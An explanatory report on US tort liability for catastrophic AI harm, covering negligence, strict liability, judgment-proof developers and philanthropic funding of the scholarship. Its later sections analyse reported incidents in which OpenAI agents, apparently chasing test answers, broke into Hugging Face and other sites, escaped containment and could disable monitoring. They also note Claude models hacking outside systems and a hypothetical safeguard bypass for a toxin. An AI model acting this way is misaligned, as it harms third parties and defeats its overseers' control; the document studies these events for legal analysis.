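# Tort liability for catastrophic AI harm: the philanthropically funded proposals, the bills and the critics

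## Liability basics, and why a catastrophe strains them

Tort law lets people sue for harm that others have wrongfully caused, other than by breaching a contract. Since 2023 a small group of legal scholars has studied how tort law could make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, pay for the catastrophic risks they create. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, made the best-known proposal. He would make developers pay for harm even when they had taken care, make them pay extra when a small accident pointed to the danger of a far larger one, and require them to carry insurance. Ketan Ramakrishnan, at Yale, would rather keep ordinary negligence law, which covers harm caused by carelessness, with some changes, and add regulation. Few rules currently bind developers before harm occurs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan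 argues that until this changes, the common law of torts will largely govern frontier AI. Judges develop that law case by case, and it differs from one US state to another.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Car accidents, punches, medical malpractice and keying someone's car are all torts, as Weil explained to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. If a driver reading her phone runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist, as plaintiff, has to show that four things are each more likely than not. The first is that she owed him a duty, which is easy to show because drivers owe reasonable care to everyone else on the road. The second is that she breached that duty, which she did by reading her phone. The third is causation, meaning that she would have stopped if she had been watching the road. The fourth is damage, which here is the broken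 leg and the wages he lost while it healed. The claim fails if any of these is missing, so a driver who runs a red light while texting but hits nobody owes no damages, even though she has broken the traffic code.

Judges decide questions of law, such as whether a duty exists, and juries decide questions of fact, such as whether a driver breached that duty and how much the injury is worth. The duty of care is broad for physical injury and much narrower for lost money or distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer would have no negligence claim, because the developer had no duty to protect customers from purely financial loss.

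### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

The cyclist's claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To explain how much care is reasonable, economists of law usually start with a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier with five other barges, shortly after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank.

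One issue in the appeal was whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* that the answer depends on the probability that the barge breaks loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

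Hand put no figures into his formula. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test he used differs somewhat from the one economists now teach under his name, which compares the cost of a further precaution with the expected harm it removes. Both tests require estimates of the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). A harbour's history gives some guide for moored barges, but for a new AI model, Weil expects trials in which opposing experts give the jury very different numbers.

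Courts deciding negligence cases also overlook some of the choices that create risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs someone over. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil thinks a court hearing an AI case would likewise look at the developer's testing and safeguards, but would probably not ask whether the company should have trained or released the model at all.

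Strict liability is liability for harm caused whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites you, the neighbour pays, however good the cage was. US courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when everyone involved is careful. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. Because care is no defence, the tiger's owner has a reason to consider whether to keep a tiger at all. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about whether courts should treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous.

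Product liability is a separate set of rules, under which sellers answer for injuries caused by defective products. It grew partly out of cases like *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a California waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued that the victim should not have to prove fault, since she could hardly know how the manufacturer ran its plant. Courts distinguish manufacturing defects, such as a flaw in a single bottle, from design defects, which affect the whole product line. Ramakrishnan thinks that an AI model's bad behaviour will usually be a question of design defect, which many courts decide by weighing risks against benefits, much as they do in negligence cases. He adds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

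### What the defendant pays

Compensatory damages are meant to make good the harm. In principle, the cyclist should be indifferent between having the accident with the money and never having the accident. Lost wages are fairly easy to count, but pain is not, so juries simply arrive at a figure. The method is weakest for deaths. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, and tort awards tend to be lower, which Weil told Filan is largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who died.

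Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. If the driver had been racing drunk past a school, a jury might well have added them. They require malice or recklessness, so ordinary carelessness does not qualify, and the due process clause of the US Constitution limits their ratio to compensatory damages. Weil wants to calculate them from injuries that never happened, but he concedes in a summary of his argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that there is no precedent for this.

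### Costs that fall on strangers

The economic case for liability rests on external costs, which fall on people outside a transaction. If a developer sells a customer access to a model, and the model then helps a third person break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear a loss that neither the developer nor the customer took into account when they agreed on a price. Companies tend to sell too much of such a product and spend too little on making it safe. Making the developer compensate the patients turns their loss into a cost for the developer. Weil sees external costs as the central policy problem of frontier AI and liability as a direct way to address it.

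Tort liability works better for some harms than for others. A pedestrian can sue the driver who hits him, but the millions of people who breathe that driver's exhaust cannot practically sue, and a fuel tax suits that harm better. Weil expects many AI harms to resemble the collision, since an investigator could trace them to one system and one company. He accepts that election interference and misinformation would be different, and that no one could bring a tort suit over them.

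AI models can also have external benefits. Ramakrishnan points out that a freely available model with strong hacking skills may help some criminals but many more defenders, most of whom pay its developer nothing. A rule that makes the developer liable for every misuse and gives it no credit for the defence could lead it to withhold a model that does more good than harm.

### A defendant that cannot pay

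All of this assumes that the defendant can pay the damages. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm. The burden (B) is $2 million and the expected loss (P times L) is $5 million, so under Hand's test the company should take the precaution. Society gains $3 million on average.

Now suppose that the company has only $10 billion to lose, including its insurance. A court cannot collect more than that, so for the company the precaution prevents a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion, which is worth $1 million. The precaution costs $2 million, so the company doesn't take it. If the accident happens, the victims bear the other $40 billion in losses.

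In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out the general theory of judgment-proof parties, which cannot pay in full the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Such a party takes too little care and also takes up dangerous activities that it ought to leave alone. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because its own loss stops at $100 million. Judgment-proof parties also may not insure. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral party buys no cover, and a risk-averse party buys none if its assets are low enough.

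Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it worse costs the company nothing more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

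Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, and a modified version of the example shows why. The precaution now lowers the chance of the $50 billion accident from 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, so some risk remains however careful the company is.

| Expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $20 million | $17 million |
| To the company, strict liability | $4 million | $5 million |
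| To the company, negligence | $4 million | $2 million |

Under strict liability, a company that pays for the precaution still has a 3-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, so it does better financially to skip it. Under negligence, a company that has taken due care owes nothing, so spending $2 million removes the whole $4 million in expected liability. With these numbers, a company has a financial reason to take the precaution under strict liability only if it has more than $20 billion to lose, and under negligence only if it has more than $5 billion to lose.

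The comparison depends partly on how care is modeled. Shavell treated it as effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. If a company spends money on care and then goes bankrupt, its victims can no longer collect that money. Shavell had noticed this complication and set it aside as unimportant. In the example, this effect is worth about $600 to the company, far too little to change its choice.

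The limits of negligence matter more. The incentive exists only if a plaintiff could identify the missing precaution and a court would agree that reasonable care required it, which is doubtful for a technology whose makers are unsure what would make it safe. The careful company in the table also pays nothing towards the $15 million of expected harm that remains, which its neighbours bear.

Lawmakers can try to close the gap between what a company owes and what it has by requiring it to hold enough assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules and notes that either may keep poorer parties out of activities worth doing.

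### Three sizes of harm

How badly liability fails depends on the size of the accident. Many conceivable AI harms are compensable, meaning the company's assets and insurance would cover them. Weil told Filan that current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. That figure is only a rough guide to the limit of compensable harm. Weil assumed a limit of $1 trillion in his own paper, and he regards the true limit as an open question.

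Other harms would be too large to insure. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages at the same rate would come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the largest policy. A court could still order the company to pay, but the company would go bankrupt and the victims would share whatever was left. After even larger disasters, no court could act, because the legal system would have collapsed or nobody would be alive to sue.

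Bankruptcy and the collapse of the courts affect victims very differently, but in either case the company loses only what it has. Weil calls both uninsurable risk because they look much alike to a company deciding beforehand how careful to be.

Legislators also use the word "catastrophic" for harms small enough to compensate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A single $10 billion insurance policy would easily cover an accident just over that threshold.

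## Who paid for the research, and what the grantees argued

Several scholars who write about liability for AI catastrophes have received money, directly or through an institution, from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its staff explain in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that they wanted a name suited to a funder and adviser working with many donors. The grants to legal scholars described here were made under the old name.

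When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given more than $4 billion through the organisation. It justified its work on AI safety by the same problem of external costs that leads Weil to argue that the law should make developers pay for the harm, but concluded that philanthropists should fund research and policy work.

### The grants

The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants for legal research on AI. They total about $5.4 million, or less than 0.2% of the $4 billion.

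| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Two research fellows for three years, papers, workshops |
| Legal Priorities Project | $170,000 | General support |
| Legal Priorities Project | $75,000 | Summer research fellowship in law and AI |
| Touro College & University System | $19,783 | Gabriel Weil's research |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | $846,265 | Running costs and field-building |
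| Hebrew University of Jerusalem | $2,725,000 | Noam Kolt's Governance of AI Lab |

The UCLA grant dates from May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to use it for work on the governance of advanced AI. The description doesn't mention liability.

Open Philanthropy gave $170,000 for general support to the Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). At the time, the project was studying how law could reduce existential risks from AI and biological threats. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — General Support*, an entry in an online database of grants, dates the grant to June 2023. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 so that summer fellows could work with the project's researchers on law and the risks of advanced AI.

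LawAI has since outgrown those two grants. It now works only on AI, and its core team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If each of them cost $100,000 a year, the $245,000 would cover about a month. Most of the money must therefore come from later grants or other donors, including Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* describes LawAI as doing research, training lawyers and advising policymakers on drafting AI rules. It also credits LawAI with giving legislators valuable guidance, although the page is a request for donations.

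Two of the grants in the table went to work that has little to do with tort law itself. Open Philanthropy supported the Vista Institute as a "field-building" organisation, one that tries to bring more academics into AI law and policy. The largest grant went to Noam Kolt's laboratory in Jerusalem for research on AI governance and "legal alignment", roughly the use of legal rules and methods to guide how AI systems behave. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* records that the grant followed an open request for proposals, and Longterm Wiki (2026) dates the grant to June 2025.

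Open Philanthropy has also supported tort research less directly, through the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. In 2024 RAND published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for AI developers and policymakers by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. Its front matter names RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to that centre. The gift followed earlier support in July 2024, so it may have come too late to pay for the primer.

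The $6 million gift is small for RAND as a whole, though it would matter much more to a single research centre. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue for the 2025 financial year at $469.7 million, about 70% of it from US federal agencies. Other donors also support some of RAND's work on AI liability. The advisory board of RAND's Feinberg Center, which studies compensation after catastrophes, at least partly funded *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion. The panel proposed six tools for governing AI, including courts, sector rules and safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet stated conditions.

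### Weil's paper and Weil's grant

The grant to Touro is the only one in the table for a named scholar's work on tort liability. That scholar, Gabriel Weil, came to AI from environmental law. He had worked on climate policy at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and he said in Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* that his interest in AI grew out of a broader interest in catastrophic risk and external costs.

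In the summer of 2023 Weil held a fellowship at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which brings natural scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars into AI safety research and pairs each with a mentor. He found that people without legal training were already discussing liability as a way to reduce AI risk, but were, in his words, "totally failing to engage with existing tort law doctrine". He set out to explain how existing doctrine would apply and how courts might change it, and posted the resulting paper in January 2024.

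Open Philanthropy described the grant's purpose only as legal research on AI governance, and Touro Law reported that Weil was using it for a research assistant, travel and other research expenses. The grant dates from February 2024, when the paper was already public, so it can't have produced the paper's thesis. Weil may have known the money was coming while he was finishing the draft, since funders usually discuss a grant for some time before they list it. Even so, $19,783 would be a small inducement for a law professor to adopt a position he would have to defend for years.

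The fellowship probably influenced Weil more than the grant did. It introduced him to people who took catastrophic AI risk seriously and drew his attention to a question they were already asking, though his legal answer seems to be his own. Open Philanthropy could still affect the debate by helping Weil do more of this work once his views were known, whether or not its staff agreed with him about strict liability.

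He has since become more prominent. According to LawAI's page *Prof Gabriel Weil*, he is a non-resident senior fellow there, sits on the board of PIBBSS and regularly consults with legislators. He has also revised and retitled the paper, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The grant may have helped pay for that version.

### Where the scholars disagree

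If the funder were buying conclusions, its grantees should agree with one another. They don't, at least on which liability rule to adopt.

| Author | Position on liability | Connection to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Weil | Strict liability, with punitive damages for risks that did not materialise and compulsory insurance | Personal research grant; fellow at LawAI |
| Ketan Ramakrishnan | Negligence, somewhat extended, plus regulation before harm occurs | Co-wrote a primer for a RAND centre that it has funded |
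| Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, with Ramakrishnan | Tort law as a stopgap, and later as a supplement to regulation | GovAI, where van der Merwe and Anderljung worked, has had its general support |
| Dean Ball | Sceptical of the case for wider developer liability | Not among the grantees listed above |

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies AI policy. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in Lawfare in May 2024 that tort law might play "a valuable auxiliary role" even after governments passed strong regulation. They limited their argument to the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, and left users, cloud providers and chip makers for later work. Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI includes a general grant recorded in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*.

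Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil and defends a negligence standard, partly because of AI's external benefits. He also thinks that any form of tort liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, so he wants regulators or neutral experts to check their work.

The table may make the evidence of the funder's neutrality look stronger than it is. Only Weil had a grant for his own research on the subject. The others are connected to the funder through institutions with many projects and several donors, and the opening note to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article names no funder. The range of views is also narrow. Weil, Ramakrishnan and the GovAI researchers all think that frontier AI could cause very large harm and that its developers should answer for some of it. None of the grantees here considers catastrophe too unlikely to shape the law.

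They also know one another. In the same opening note, Ramakrishnan thanks Weil and Ball for suggestions and conversations. He also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy; Helen Toner, who investigated the UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an organisation affiliated with a sponsor of California's SB 1047. Academics routinely thank people they disagree with, so the list is weak evidence of anyone's conclusions, but it does suggest that a few dozen people read and discussed much of this work before the public saw it.

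One finding in the RAND primer reads more like advice to allies than a description of the law. It is addressed to "safety-focused policymakers, developers, and advocates" and explains how to strengthen developers' incentives, according to the text reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), a legal blog post. Courts look at industry custom when they decide what reasonable care requires, so people who develop new safety procedures, publicise them and get industry bodies to adopt them can make it riskier for other companies to skip them. The legal point is sound, and a defence lawyer could use it too.

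### The criticism of the funder's influence

The best-known criticism of Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy was about its influence in Washington, not tort scholarship. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

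Critics feared that the money was drawing officials towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. They also suspected that the resulting rules would suit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND rejected these accusations. RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it, and LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* makes a similar commitment to independence. These assurances are hard for an outsider to test, and they don't address the concern that donors can influence which questions get studied, even when the research itself is unbiased.

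The suspicion about favouring the leading companies fits the liability proposals poorly. Strict liability and punitive damages would cost the largest developers the most, because they train the models most likely to do great harm. Compulsory insurance is a partial exception, since a large company might find cover more easily than a start-up. Insurers would also have an interest in such a rule. Liberty Mutual and State Farm are among RAND's donors, and the Charles Koch Foundation is among its clients, so a reader of RAND's work might consider their interests as well as Open Philanthropy's.

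The complaint about neglecting present harms is stronger. Recent state and federal bills on AI liability mostly respond to harms that plaintiffs have already alleged, such as suicides linked to chatbots, while the funded scholars have concentrated on disasters that haven't happened. Ramakrishnan observes, however, that earlier legal scholarship on AI liability dealt mostly with narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices. Hardly anyone was working on catastrophic harm from general-purpose models, so a philanthropist looking for neglected problems would naturally fund that work. Scholars who aren't on the list of grantees have reached similar conclusions, including Renee Henson, who defended strict liability for catastrophic AI harm in the *Temple Law Review* in 2024.

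Ball, one of the sharper critics of the liability advocates, calls most of them "neither craven nor cynical" in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He compares them to earlier generations of tort reformers who also believed they were doing good, and concedes that the advocates have a point.

Readers can check most of the legal argument, including Weil's description of the cases on abnormally dangerous activities, by looking up the sources. The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to check because there is no record of past ones to count, so a shared funder and a shared circle of colleagues could matter most here. People who have spent years among others worried about AI catastrophe may put the probability higher than outsiders would, even if nobody asked them to. Under Hand's formula, the amount worth spending on a precaution rises in proportion to that probability.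 For an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, a 1-in-1,000 chance justifies spending up to $50 million on a precaution that removes the risk, while a 1-in-1,000,000 chance justifies only $50,000.

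## Working out what a developer would owe under present US law

A court hearing a case about a large AI accident today would begin with ordinary tort doctrine. RAND's 2024 primer covers negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and public nuisance. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude in it that careless developers face considerable liability, but that courts in different states may disagree on important points.

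Two cases help show where they might disagree. In the first, which is hypothetical, a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards, gets its help making a toxin and kills 40 people in a railway station. The second happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they opened five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' material.

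### Whose conduct counts

Hugging Face did not know at first whom it could sue. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to come forward, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary published by Newsroom America. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of far more serious incidents.

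If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable under the rule of vicarious liability, no matter how carefully it had hired and trained that person. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't extend to AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons with duties of their own. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also a poor fit, because it covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. A plaintiff therefore has to show that OpenAI's staff were at fault.

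Weil also considers what would happen if the law did give AI systems tort duties. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high test score, the job they had been given, so OpenAI would probably be liable. A model pursuing its own goal would resemble the second bouncer, and its developer would probably escape vicarious liability. This is awkward because a model with its own goals could be more dangerous.

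### The duty to strangers

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey write that the general duty to take reasonable care applies to AI developers by default, even if no legislature passes an AI liability law. The families of the people killed in the station could rely on this duty, although some courts narrow it when a third person commits the crime.

Hugging Face has a weaker claim because its main loss may be the cost of cleaning up, and the duty rarely covers purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied that limit to businesses that lost trade but suffered no property damage after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have to argue that tampering with its servers damaged its property, and OpenAI could answer that the servers still worked.

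Ramakrishnan proposes, though no court has to follow him, that courts widen developers' duty so that people can recover for financial or emotional injury when a model acts much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a company's computers with stolen passwords would seem to qualify.

Data-breach cases offer limited help because they concern the company that lost the data, not the intruder. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, points out that companies holding sensitive data must protect it with reasonable care, and that customers have sued over missing firewalls and known flaws. Customers could use these cases against Hugging Face, whose software had two flaws that the agents exploited.

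### Reasonable care when the practice is new

Because courts rely heavily on industry custom, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey suggest that AI developers test for dangerous capabilities, train models to refuse unsafe requests, monitor use and protect model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

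Following industry custom is not conclusive proof of reasonable care, however. In 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and few other tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand, who also devised the negligence formula, held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer therefore can't rely entirely on having taken the same precautions as its few competitors.

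The families in the poisoning case would ask for the developer's test results and for records of the poisoner's account. If competitors blocked requests like his and the developer didn't, the families would have a good case on breach. If the developer had the same safeguards as its competitors and he found a new way around them, the families would need an expert to identify a further precaution that was worth its cost.

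Hugging Face would have a harder time faulting OpenAI for weakening the restrictions that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Weil thinks this was not clearly unreasonable, because testing a less restricted model has benefits. A developer that tests only the restricted version may never learn what the model could do if someone removed the restrictions. The primer recommends testing for dangerous capabilities as a form of care.

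The better argument is that the developer failed to contain its agents, because a jury can understand a missed warning much more easily than a dispute about how to train a model. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping before the break-in, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also alleges that the company had assured the public that it ran the tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

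OpenAI later announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Under evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use such improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. A plaintiff can sometimes use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company denies it.

### How a safety policy becomes evidence

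A company's own rules can also help a plaintiff. Courts often let juries see them, but breaking one doesn't by itself prove negligence, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Suppose a developer's policy is to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet, and its records show that one test continued for two hours after that happened. The policy suggests that the company knew of the danger, and makes it hard to argue that stopping the test would have been too burdensome.

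California makes a similar allegation about a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. IBTimes UK reports that an agent escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until staff intervened. The evidence of carelessness may be stronger here than for the July break-in, but the agent doesn't seem to have injured anyone, so there would be no negligence claim.

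Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss statutes, industry standards and best practices as evidence of negligence in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In many states, violating a safety statute can establish breach if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A voluntary standard carries less weight, but an expert witness can use it to tell the jury what competent developers do.

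All this gives a company a reason to publish less, as Ramakrishnan fears. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. But if competitors test for a danger and publish the results, a company that never looked for it will find it difficult to defend its ignorance.

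### When a criminal comes between the developer and the victim

The first of two causation questions is whether the poisoner would have succeeded without the model. If he was a trained chemist working from a textbook, the model may have saved him a week, and the families would probably lose. If he had no training and the model corrected mistakes that would otherwise have stopped him, their claim would be much stronger. They need only show that he would more likely than not have failed without the model, but the evidence may consist of a long conversation and two experts who disagree about what he could have done alone.

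The second question is whether his crime breaks the legal connection between the developer and the deaths. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if that crime was reasonably foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that courts apply this test unevenly. Some require the crime to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even then. One such claim failed in 2001, when New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns.

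Developers have discussed weapons misuse publicly for years and built safeguards against it, which makes the crime easier to foresee. They can reply that nobody has yet committed a crime of quite this kind. The families have the better argument on general principle, because it would be odd to excuse a defendant on account of the crime that made the precaution necessary.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own agents did the damage, with no human criminal between the company and the victim. The law doesn't treat the agents as persons, so OpenAI can hardly blame them as independent wrongdoers. The dispute would be about foreseeability. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

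Earlier events may support him. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. What OpenAI knew in July matters, because learning of the earlier incidents afterwards wouldn't have helped it foresee the attack. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the company did know its agents were out of control.

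Later defendants will find it harder to argue that they were surprised by what their AI did. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but companies that follow it could not. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models hacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. A court would need to establish when each one happened and what Anthropic's staff had learned by then.

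### Whether the model is a product

Product liability would let a plaintiff attack the model's design instead of its maker's conduct. Hyperdimensional points out that no US statute gives software general immunity. If courts decide that software is a product, the families could argue that a safer design was available, perhaps with better filters for questions about toxins. The developer would reply that those filters would also block chemistry students and doctors.

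Some courts ask instead whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test fits the poisoning poorly, because the poisoner was himself the consumer and the model worked as he wanted. Other courts let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction. If the brakes on a new car fail, for instance, the driver may not have to identify the faulty part.

Hugging Face would have trouble using any of these rules. They apply mainly to companies that sell or distribute products, and at least one of the models in the attack was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing internally. Ramakrishnan sees internal use, the storage of model weights and open-source release as limits on the scope of product liability.

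He proposes bringing the malfunction rule into negligence law. When a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to behave as safely as people are entitled to expect, he would let the case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This rule would help Hugging Face greatly, because the most useful evidence is in OpenAI's files. It would not impose strict liability, because OpenAI could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

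### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, summaries of the common law that courts often follow. The Second Restatement lists six factors that courts weigh together to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

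The Third Restatement has a shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Weil argues that the Hugging Face incident supports strict liability. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had isolated them, but they still got out. He puts frontier AI development in the same category as blasting and crop dusting.

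California's allegations weigh against strict liability, because if OpenAI could have prevented the attack by watching its agents properly, ordinary care was enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented it. A plaintiff can argue negligence and strict liability in the same lawsuit, but strong evidence of negligence may weaken the strict liability claim.

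The July incident also has a simpler problem under the Third Restatement, which is concerned with physical harm. That plainly includes the 40 deaths in the station but probably not unauthorised access to data.

Whether the activity is in common usage depends largely on how the court defines it. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. Blasting is a helpful comparison, since many people drive through tunnels but few handle dynamite. The activity's value is harder to weigh, because a judge would have to set AI's benefits in medicine or programming against a risk that nobody can measure well. The location factor is barely relevant to software that runs in data centres and serves users everywhere.

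A third party's crime doesn't always defeat strict liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a storage site for explosives near Anchorage to hide a theft, and Alaska's Supreme Court still held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable. But US courts have generally refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous, partly because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. A court would have to decide whether providing a chatbot is more like storing explosives or selling guns.

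Ramakrishnan may also influence liability law through the American Law Institute's project on AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names him and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as the project's reporters, the scholars who draft the text. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, so his role may make a strict liability rule less likely, though the institute's members have to approve the final text.

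### Open weights, fine-tuning and shared blame

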